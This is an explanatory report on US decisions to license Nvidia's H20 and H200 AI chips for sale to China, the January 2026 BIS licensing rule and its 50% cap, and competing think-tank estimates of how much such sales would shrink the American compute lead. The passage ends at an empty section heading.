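# How much Nvidia H20 and H200 sales to China would add to Chinese AI capability

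## The two chips, the decisions to license them, and how AI compute is counted

The H20 and the H200 are AI chips designed by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December President Trump agreed to let Chinese buyers have the much more powerful H200 as well. Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese developers on American technology, while opponents warned that China would gain the one input to AI that it cannot yet make in quantity for itself. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power, or *compute*, the chips would add to what Chinese companies already have, and how much that would improve Chinese AI.

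### What the chips are for

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called its weights. *Training* builds the model: chips repeatedly run text or other data through it, compare the output with the correct answer and adjust the weights. The size of the model and of the dataset largely determine the number of arithmetic operations, so finishing in weeks rather than centuries requires splitting the work among many chips. A single H200 at its full rated speed would need about 1,600 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand of them would need about six days at that speed, but a few times longer in practice, because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers also keep making the runs bigger, because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models.

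*Inference* is running a finished model to produce answers. One answer takes little compute, but a popular service produces millions, and models that reason at length before answering need far more compute for each. The usual limit on inference is *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. This is because a model writes its answer one word-fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip fetches the weights from memory again and does little arithmetic with them. In training, processing speed is usually the limit, because developers already hold the data and can feed it to the chip in large batches.

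Companies link chips into clusters for both purposes. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study of the H200 decision by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes one of the largest clusters, the Colossus site of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In June 2025 Colossus held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s. The H100, H200 and H20 belong to Nvidia's *Hopper* generation, and the GB200 and B300 belong to its successor, *Blackwell*. Hopper chips still supplied more than 70% of the processing power at Colossus.

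Engineers measure processing speed in *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second. A chip performs more operations per second when it uses fewer bits for each number, but its rounding errors are larger. Hopper chips can calculate with as few as 8 bits (the *FP8* format) and Blackwell chips with as few as 4 (*FP4*). The table gives FP8 speeds in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s) and compares the Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the end of 2025.

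| Chip | FP8 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500–5,000 | 8.0 | 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 (8-bit) | about 3.2 | 2025 |

The Nvidia speeds are the ones the Institute for Progress uses, though the B300's speed varies with the system it is installed in. The 910C figures are calculated from the institute's comparison, in which the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more bandwidth than the 910C.

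Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy export rules, cutting what the rules limited and keeping most of the rest. As a result, the H20 has 15% of the H200's processing speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. The H200's raw processing speed is 6.7 times the H20's, somewhat more than the "almost 6x" in the institute's summary. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, with six stacks of newer *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) instead of five older ones. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to the processor. It is scarce worldwide, and the United States restricts its export to China.

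The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, rates chips by its own measure, *total processing performance* (TPP). TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), and the H200 has a TPP of 15,832. The B300's highest result is in FP4, where its TPP is somewhere between 54,000 and 60,000.

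### From the H20 ban to the H200 announcement

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) traces the export controls back to August 2022, when the US government restricted sales to China of the A100 and H100, then the company's strongest chips. In October 2023 the government restricted more chips, including the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had slowed down for Chinese customers to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules.

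On 9 April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20 too, according to Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator. It required a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The H20 had kept these features under the earlier rules. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and that it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that no longer had a market.

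The reversal came three months later, late on 14 July, when Nvidia announced that it would sell the H20 to China again (Fortune, 2025). The company did not yet have licences, but it wrote that it was filing applications and that the government had "assured" it of approval.

Under a plan the administration introduced in August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the government would take 15% of the proceeds (Fortune, 2025). On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licences but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. She added that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it.

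Nvidia meanwhile wanted to sell China a Blackwell chip. The candidate was the B30A, which had roughly half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at roughly half the price, so it would have offered about the same performance per dollar. The administration refused. On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that Blackwell was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time" (Clifford, 2025, *Nvidia's Blackwell Not For Sale to China 'At This Time'*). Two days later the news site The Information reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit B30A sales. *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2025) repeated the report and added that Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers.

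Trump announced a compromise a month after that refusal. On 8 December he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, but not Blackwell or the coming Rubin generation (Fortune, 2025). The government's share rose to 25%. The form of this payment mattered because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A White House spokesperson told reporters, including DW, that it would be an import tax. The chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, be taxed on arrival, and then go to China.

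### The January 2026 rule

BIS turned the announcement into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it filed on 13 January 2026 and which took effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a *presumption of denial*, meaning that it refused them by default. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, and the rule also names AMD's MI325X. The B300 exceeds both limits. A B30A with half the B300's processing power would have a TPP of 27,000 to 30,000, which is also too high, so the rule codifies the November refusal.

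Case-by-case review gives nobody a right to export. BIS can still refuse, and the presumption of denial remains for chips that would reach China from a third country and for sales to the foreign data centres of Chinese companies. To get the more lenient review at all, an exporter has to certify a number of things:

- American customers come first. The exports must not delay any existing or new order from a US customer, and production for China must not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
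- Shipments to China and Macau must stay within 50% of shipments of the same product to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
- The exporter must pass on to BIS the buyer's procedures for screening customers, describe its physical security, and list any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not hand model weights trained on them to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
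- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do the testing there, and may hold no stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch and does not have to examine every chip.

The laboratory verifies that a chip is what the exporter says it is, but BIS relies on the certifications to establish who will use it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, doubt that anyone can audit those certifications well once the chips are in China. They also interpret the requirement to send the chips through an American laboratory as a way to make them subject to the tariff. The dates fit that interpretation, since on 14 January, one day after BIS filed its rule, Trump signed Proclamation 11002 (reproduced in the Federal Register's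 *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The proclamation imposes a 25% tariff, effective from 15 January, on a narrow set of advanced chips that enter the United States but are not for use there, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* by the law firm White & Case. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave a different justification for the policy in the bureau's press release, saying that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

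The 50% cap matters most for how much compute could reach China. In the preamble, BIS describes the cap in terms of shipments of the product. In the binding regulation, it compares total TPP exported with total TPP shipped to American customers since the product first went on sale. The two measures give the same result for a single model, since every H200 has the same TPP. Counting from the first sale has more effect, because it makes the cap a running total and gives a chip with years of American sales a large allowance. On a literal reading, a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have an allowance of zero, because it would have no American sales.

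Two think tanks have estimated the cap. In a January analysis, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in all and assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. Half of that is 850,000 chips, and CNAS estimated that including AMD's MI325X would raise the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates about 890,000 for the two products together. The cap is unlikely to grow much because American purchases of the H200 have largely levelled off.

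The supply conditions could limit sales before the cap does. The Institute for Progress points out that the H200 uses the same type of HBM as Blackwell chips and competes with them for packaging and similar production lines. If BIS enforced the capacity clause strictly while those parts were scarce, Nvidia could sell what it had in stock but would struggle to justify making more for China. All of these figures are upper limits on what Washington would permit. Beijing had its own restrictions on imports, so actual deliveries could be lower.

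### How analysts count compute

A country's AI chips vary in power, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total processing power. At FP8, an H200 counts as 1 because it shares the H100's processor, an H20 as 0.15, an Ascend 910C as about 0.76, and a B300 as roughly 2.3 to 2.5. A shipment of 100,000 H20s is thus 15,000 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory, so it overstates the capability of chips with slow memory and understates that of chips with fast memory, particularly the H20.

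*B300-equivalents* work the same way with a newer chip as the standard, but the result depends much more on the number format. At FP8, one H200 counts as 0.40 to 0.44 of a B300. If developers can make full use of FP4, which the H200 lacks, the B300's speed triples and the H200 counts as only 0.13 to 0.15. Using TPP, the figure is 0.26 to 0.29. All three rates come from the same specification sheets, so an analyst could convert 850,000 H200s to either 370,000 or 110,000 B300-equivalents without making an arithmetic error.

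A second choice concerns time. The *installed stock* is all the compute that a country has at a given date, and *annual additions* are what it acquires in one year. Suppose that a country holds 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, adds 200,000 in a year from other sources, and then receives a shipment of 100,000:

100,000 ÷ 200,000 = 50% of the year's additions; 100,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 5% of the stock.

Those numbers are invented, but the January cap produces a similar contrast. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that just under a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. But 850,000 H200s would equal only about 8% of the computing power of all the Hopper and Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025, which the Institute for Progress puts at 21.4 zettaFLOP/s (a zettaFLOP/s is a billion TFLOP/s). A country's stock of chips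 is the better guide to what its developers can run today, while additions to that stock better show where the country is heading.

The *compute advantage* is American compute divided by Chinese compute, and it means little without a year and a unit. The institute counts compute produced in 2026, so its ratios cover that year's additions, not everything the two countries own. A ratio of hardware also does not translate directly into a ratio of ability, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from algorithms. The *frontier lag* measures the resulting gap in ability as the number of months between the best American model reaching some measured level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level.

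## The case that sales would sharply shrink the American compute lead

Four American research organisations have made the fullest case against the sales: the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They argue that Chinese factories can make so few AI chips that an order of ordinary size for Nvidia can multiply the compute Chinese companies acquire in a year. Estimates of the effect range from roughly tripling China's annual supply to bringing it near parity with the United States.

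### Why chips matter, and why older ones do too

Chris McGuire, a CFR fellow and former US official, concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that hardware is the only part of AI where the United States has a significant advantage. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published the same month, McGuire adds that chip controls are the only American policy that can slow Chinese AI.

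Leading Chinese developers describe the shortage in similar terms. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, quoted several of them to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in January 2026, in testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026). Four days before the testimony, Lin Junyang of Alibaba told a summit at Tsinghua University that, because of the compute gap, there was at most a 20% chance of the world's leading AI company being Chinese within five years. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said the main bottleneck was production capacity, including the equipment China needs to make its own chips. Chinese developers could get around that bottleneck by buying H200s.

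Opponents of the sales argue that the H200 would still be useful despite its age, because developers train models on clusters and can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress puts the extra cost of an H200 training cluster at about 50%, which Beijing could partly subsidise. It also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Huawei does not plan to release a chip as good as the H200 until the last quarter of 2027.

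More chips would let Chinese companies train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* (2026), McGuire also expects them to build data centres abroad that compete with American cloud companies. No Chinese company does this at scale today, according to McGuire. The January rule is meant to prevent it by keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres in other countries. McGuire calls that restriction double-edged because it would keep all the American chips inside China, where companies could use them for training, and free Huawei's chips for use overseas.

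Since 2022 the American aim had been "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase McGuire quotes. By that standard, a fall from a twentyfold advantage to a sixfold one would be a serious loss, even though the United States would still be well ahead.

### Nine scenarios from the Institute for Progress

The institute first built its model for the B30A, the Blackwell chip that the administration refused to license. In IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), American companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, of which Nvidia accounts for 4.34 million. Chinese companies produce 167,000. To get that number, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output and added half as much again for other Chinese designers. American customers receive 75% of the American chips that do not go to China, and customers in partner countries receive the rest. Without exports or smuggling,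 the American advantage is therefore:

0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 = 31.

This calculation uses TPP, the performance measure in the export rules. For its December study of the H200, the institute instead made two calculations, one for each number format. A B300 has a TPP of 60,000 based on its FP4 speed, but its FP8 speed would give it only 40,000. Huawei's chips do not support FP4, so their ratings stay the same. Counting at FP8 therefore raises Chinese production to about 250,000 B300-equivalents and reduces the American advantage from 31-fold to 21-fold.

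For the FP4 calculation, the institute assumes that the B300's threefold gain in speed applies to 70% of American compute, which covers all of Nvidia's production and about half of Google's. This makes the American total 2.4 times as large (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and raises the advantage to 49. The published range of 21 to 49 therefore comes from a single hardware forecast, calculated at 21 for FP8 and 49 for FP4.

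The nine scenarios vary how many chips China gets and whether supply can expand to meet its demand. Three have no legal exports. One of these has no smuggling either, and in the other two China smuggles 4% of American production. In the remaining six, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, 45% of it, or 45% of the whole American industry's planned output. The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls, and the 45% reflects how heavily China stockpiled foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. The October text gives 31% for one of the industry-wide scenarios, but only 45% reproduces its result. Each amount has an *elastic* version, in which factories make additional chips for China, and an *inelastic* version, in which China's chips come out of other customers' orders.

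For the H200, the institute assumes that China spends the same money as it would have on B30As but gets 70% as much compute for it. In the lowest sales scenario at FP8, China's additions in 2026 are:

- H200s: 0.26 × 4,340,000 × 0.7 = 790,000 B300-equivalents
- Chinese chips: 250,000
- smuggled Blackwells: 276,000

That gives China about 1.32 million, against 5.17 million for American customers, a ratio of 3.9. The highest scenario, with inelastic supply, leaves American customers 3.3 million and gives China 2.7 million, a ratio of 1.2. At FP4, the ratios are 6.6 and 2.1, if the chips that Americans lose can all use FP4. The calculation leaves out a possible Chinese subsidy of up to $15 billion, which the institute mentions, but its results are still within about 0.1 of each published ratio for the sales scenarios.

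| Number format | No exports, no smuggling: published (rebuilt) | Lowest sales: published (rebuilt) | Highest sales: published (rebuilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 21 (20.6) | 4.0 (3.9) | 1.3 (1.2) |
| FP4 | 49 (49.5) | 6.7 (6.6) | 2.1 (2.1) |

The main text of the study has a labelling error. It says the range 4.0 to 1.3 assumes that American companies use FP4 at scale, but then gives 6.7 to 2.1 as the result if they do use it. The first statement is evidently missing a "not", which is also missing from the Institute for Progress's PDF edition. FP4 must increase the American advantage because it speeds up Blackwells, which American companies have in quantity and Chinese companies could get only by smuggling.

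The summary's range of 6.7 to 1.2 combines the top of the FP4 range with the bottom of the FP8 range. The summary also gives 1.2 where the main text gives 1.3, but the recalculated value is 1.24 and the difference is immaterial. The correct ranges are 4.0 to about 1.2 or 1.3 at FP8, down from 21, and 6.7 to 2.1 at FP4, down from 49.

Those comparisons overstate the effect of legal sales because their starting points exclude smuggling and their end points include it. With smuggling but no legal sales, the same arithmetic gives an advantage of about 10 at FP8 and 11 or 12 at FP4. Legal sales in the lowest scenario would then reduce the FP8 advantage from about 10 to 4. That is still a large effect, but smuggling accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent loss from 21 to 4. In IFP's October study, smuggling alone causes a similar drop, from 31 to 11.7.

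The study states the amounts as shares of production. In chips, the lowest scenario is about 2 million H200s, the middle one 3.5 million and the highest the equivalent of 5.5 million. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, at around $27,000 each, so the lowest scenario has some support in actual demand. The highest would cost about $148 billion at that price, nearly as much as the $155 billion that IFP projected for Nvidia's entire data-centre chip revenue in fiscal 2026. It would also exceed the 4.3 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The near-parity figure of 1.3 is therefore best treated as an outer limit.

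### McGuire's three million chips

McGuire's December estimate compares the computing power China could acquire with and without the sales, and leaves out American compute. It assumes that Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. McGuire defends these numbers by noting that China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, while 3 million H200s would be only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. But McGuire expects Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips that year, and 3 million would equal 44% of that number. It is also more than the roughly 2 million H200s Nvidia had sold to all its customers by the end of 2025.

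For the baseline, McGuire sets out two paths for Huawei's production. The median path has 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the high path has 2 million and 4 million. The H200 estimate uses high-end production figures to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. The high path would supply the equivalent of at most about 1.5 million H200s in 2026 and 3 million in 2027. Those totals assume that every Huawei chip is as good as the Ascend 910C, but the true totals are smaller because half of the 2026 chips and all of the 2027 chips are Ascend 950s, which have a lower TPP.

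Adding 3 million H200s to a domestic supply of at most 1.5 million would increase it roughly threefold or more. That agrees with McGuire's claim, in the CFR collection, that the sales would "at least triple" what China could add in 2026. China would acquire about 4.5 million H200-equivalents that year, more than its factories could supply in 2027 even on the high path. If Huawei kept doubling its output, it would pass that level in 2028. On the median path, China would acquire less in total, but its factories would not match that amount until 2029. McGuire calls this a "two-to-three-year boost" in the computing power China can acquire, which does not by itself establish how far Chinese models would advance.

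McGuire then divides the 3 million chips equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each company would receive 750,000 in 2026 and another 1,125,000 the next year. A data centre holding one company's whole 2026 share would be about 2.7 times as large as xAI's Colossus, which McGuire counts as about 275,000 H200-equivalents (McGuire rounds the ratio to three).

This supports the claim that China could build world-class sites, but the comparison favours that claim in two ways. It assumes that each company would put all its H200s in one location, although each also has customers to serve. It also compares Chinese sites that would open in 2026 or later with Colossus, the largest site operating in 2025. McGuire acknowledges that larger American data centres were under construction and claims only that the Chinese ones would remain competitive.

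### Estimates under the January cap

The January rule replaced these open-ended amounts with the 50% cap, which CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates at 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS assumes that American customers account for 85% of sales, the same as the American share of the world's AI compute outside China. It also assumes that Washington will license only the two models subject to the 25% tariff. If Washington licensed every chip that meets the technical limits, including the H100, CNAS estimates that the total would be 2.3 million.

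CNAS takes its baseline from two forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Bloomberg reported plans for 600,000 of them plus 100,000 of a stronger model, the 910D. After converting both forecasts by TPP, CNAS averages them to 390,000 H200-equivalents. The cap then adds:

890,000 ÷ 390,000 = 2.3 times Chinese production.

CNAS describes this as "over twice" what Chinese factories would produce. The claim of a tripling that sometimes appears alongside CNAS's figures comes from *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It uses CNAS's figure of 390,000 and concludes that 700,000 to 900,000 H200s would approximately triple the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise add. The two descriptions are compatible, because adding imports of 2.3 times domestic production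 to that production brings the year's total to 3.3 times domestic production. However, the imports alone would not be triple the domestic supply, and the total compute in China would not triple.

CNAS also finds that the 890,000 H200s allowed under the cap would have twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre and nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. The second comparison is doubtful, because IFP's March study puts OpenAI's compute at that date at about 2 million H200-equivalents, which would make the cap less than half of it. CNAS concludes that the capped quantity is enough to train models as good as the American frontier models of January 2026. That conclusion does not depend on matching OpenAI's total, since a training run uses only part of a company's chips.

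IAPS uses the same 890,000 in its 2026 brief but reports a larger effect, an increase of over 250% in China's "total processing power" relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That percentage fits only a year's supply, not the installed stock that the word "total" suggests. An increase of over 250% implies a baseline of at most 356,000 H200-equivalents. IFP estimates that the processor dies TSMC made for Huawei through 2024 would alone be enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1.1 million H200s. China's installed stock must therefore be well above the IAPS baseline, even if Huawei could not turn all those dies into working chips.

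Two other comparisons in the brief concern DeepSeek. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would match xAI's second large site, Colossus 2, as it stood in March 2026. (McGuire's similar figure of 275,000 is for the original Colossus.) The cap would cover three clusters of that size, but DeepSeek would have to obtain nearly a third of all the exported chips to build one. With 100,000 H200s, it could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. That number is calculated from the rate at which an H200 can produce text, so it indicates hardware capacity and does not account for demand or the other costs of such a service.

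An earlier memo, IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), equates the cap of 900,000 H200-equivalents to about two years of Chinese production. It takes the cap from CNAS and the production range, 227,400 to 606,400 a year, from IFP. Across that range, the cap equals one and a half to four years of production. Because IAPS borrowed these figures, its agreement with CNAS and IFP is not independent confirmation. IAPS expects the cap to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first as American customers buy more H200s, whereas CNAS expects it to stay almost level.

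McGuire estimated in January that sales of about 1 million H200s would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250%. IFP's March study estimates that sales would be limited to between 817,000 and 1 million chips, and that the upper figure would provide about four times as much compute as China could produce itself that year. According to IFP, the sales could also reduce the supply of chips to American customers. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, needs eight of the same type. If memory is the bottleneck, each additional H200 displaces three-quarters of a B200, and the United States and its partners would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power at FP8 as China gains.

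That ratio applies only to newly made chips, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. The loss of chips for American customers would also have a modest effect on the lead, which would shrink mainly because China's total starts so low. Making 1 million new H200s would reduce the compute that IFP expects American customers to add in 2026 by at most 13%, even if they bore the whole loss. The same chips would increase China's additions by about 160% on IFP's December baseline.

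CNAS concedes that, in the longer term, the American lead will widen again if American compute continues to triple each year while exports to China stay at a fixed number of chips. McGuire answers that the limit may not stay fixed. Applying the same 50% formula to Blackwell chips in 2027 could permit 2.5 million GB300s, which McGuire estimates would increase the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000%.

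### How much depends on the number of chips

The table below puts the estimates side by side. Where an organisation states only a result, the baseline is the one its result implies.

| Estimate | H200s assumed | Chinese supply without sales | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | 2.0–5.5 million (calculated) | 630,000 H200-equivalents in 2026 | US compute added in 2026 ÷ Chinese, at FP8 and FP4 | 21 falls to 4.0–1.3; 49 falls to 6.7–2.1 |
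| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million in 2026, 4.5 million in 2027 | At most 1.5 million H200-equivalents in 2026 | TPP acquired in a year | At least triple; a level otherwise out of reach until 2028 or 2029 |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 890,000 | 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026 | TPP relative to Chinese production | Adds over twice domestic output |
| IAPS, memo on the January rule | 900,000 | 227,400–606,400 H200-equivalents a year | Years of Chinese production | About two years |
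| McGuire, January 2026 | About 1 million | About 400,000 H200-equivalents (implied) | Compute installed in 2026 | Adds 250% |
| IFP, March 2026 | 817,000–1 million | About 250,000 H200-equivalents (implied) | Computing power relative to Chinese production | About four times domestic output |
| IAPS, 2026 brief | 890,000 | At most 356,000 H200-equivalents (implied) | Processing power relative to the 2026 baseline | Adds over 250% |

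The next table isolates the effect of quantity by putting different numbers of H200s into a single model. It uses the institute's December assumptions, with elastic supply and no smuggling. The last column shows how the same shipments would change China's supply on CNAS's lower baseline.

| H200s sold in 2026 | US advantage at FP8 | US advantage at FP4 | China's additions as a multiple of its own output (CNAS baseline) |
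|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| 890,000 | 8.6 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 2 million | 5.0 | 12 | 6.1 |
| 3 million | 3.6 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| 5.5 million | 2.1 | 5.1 | 15 |

Raising sales from the January cap to McGuire's 3 million chips divides the American advantage by 2.4. Much of the contrast between the December warnings and the later ones therefore comes from the rule's reduction in the number of chips. But measuring compute in FP4 instead of FP8 multiplies the advantage by the same factor, even when the number of chips stays the same. The format matters much less for estimates that compare H200s with Huawei's output, because neither the H200 nor the Ascend 910C can calculate in FP4.

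All these ratios describe one year's additions. IFP's October study put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold, far below the 31-fold advantage in new production. Exports at the cap would slow the growth of that existing lead more than reverse it, because 890,000 H200s amount to about 7% of the compute, counted at FP8, that IFP expects American customers to add in 2026.

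The estimates made after the January rule differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much China itself produces. They all assume sales of between 817,000 and 1 million chips, which would add 2.1 to 2.6 times Chinese production on CNAS's baseline, but their published results range from just over two times to about four times. McGuire's two estimates differ for the same reason. In the January estimate, 1 million H200s add 250% to China's supply for the year. On the high production path from December, they would have added only about two-thirds, or somewhat more after accounting for the weaker Ascend 950.

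## The case for selling, and for selling limited numbers or older chips

Nvidia, the Trump administration and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, have argued for the sales without estimating how much compute China would gain. Their case is mainly about who will supply China's chips in later years. They expect sales to slow Huawei, help pay for American research and keep Chinese developers on American products, and they doubt that older chips would let China catch up. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace take a middle position, treating the sales as settled policy and asking how many chips the United States can sell without giving up its lead.

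### A protected market for Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling to China on the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in May 2025, seven weeks after the US government restricted the H20. He said American policy assumed that China could not make AI chips, and that this was "clearly wrong". He argued that China will have AI with or without Nvidia, so keeping Nvidia out only protects Chinese chipmakers from American competition at home until they are ready to export. Fortune (2025) reported that by October he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, down from 95%.

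At an event published as CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang cited 5G mobile networks as a precedent, arguing that Huawei built up scale with a billion phone users at home and then exported its equipment. He added that China's semiconductor industry doubles every year while the industry elsewhere grows by 20–30%. At those rates, China would close a tenfold gap in about five years, but the rates are for semiconductors of all kinds. If American AI compute triples each year, as in the CNAS projection, China would fall further behind even if it doubled its own each year.

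The administration adopted the same argument. The day after Nvidia announced the H20's return, White House AI adviser David Sacks said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). In December, ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* cited as evidence that the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, after Washington had cleared the H20 in August. ITIF concludes that the American ban had been doing what China wanted.

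That episode also shows a weakness in the plan, because Beijing can block American chips whenever they threaten Huawei. Four days after Trump's H200 announcement, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips" and was unsure that the approach would work, as reported in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains Huawei's position differently. He told Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, that Huawei's chips are poor because of export controls, including the first Trump administration's decision to cut the company off from TSMC's advanced production. If Allen is right, access to manufacturing limits Huawei more than access to customers does.

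In the short run, selling H200s gives China more compute, but the amount depends on what the chips replace. If each H200 replaced one Ascend 910C, which has about 76% of its processing power, China would gain about a quarter of an H200 per chip. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, China would gain the full processing power of each H200 and Huawei would lose no sales. Supporters expect that, in the long run, H200 sales would slow Huawei's growth and leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have. Huang, Sacks and ITIF do not say how many fewer chips Huawei would make in any given year, so readers cannot weigh that later loss against the immediate gain.

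### Revenue for American research

ITIF argues that sales to China would move money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, which could spend it on the next generation of chips. It therefore opposes the US government's 25% share of the sales revenue.

On Nvidia's May 2025 call, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the Chinese market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion, and that the H20 restriction would cost Nvidia about $8 billion in revenue the following quarter, roughly 15% of what it would otherwise have earned. The January cap would limit sales to less than $50 billion. CNAS thought it would allow 850,000 H200s, which would sell for about $23 billion at the reported price of $27,000 each. The government's 25% share would be nearly $6 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $39 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

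None of these figures shows how much of the money would go into research or how much sooner better chips would arrive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objects, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, that Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes. Sales to China would then bring in extra money only if the chips came from unsold stock or from production capacity that other customers do not need. Nvidia reportedly still had a large stock of H200s, so the objection applies more to newly made chips than to the first shipments.

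This part of the case implies no direct change in Chinese capability, but a wider American lead over several years if China does not also get the improved chips.

### Chinese developers and Nvidia's software

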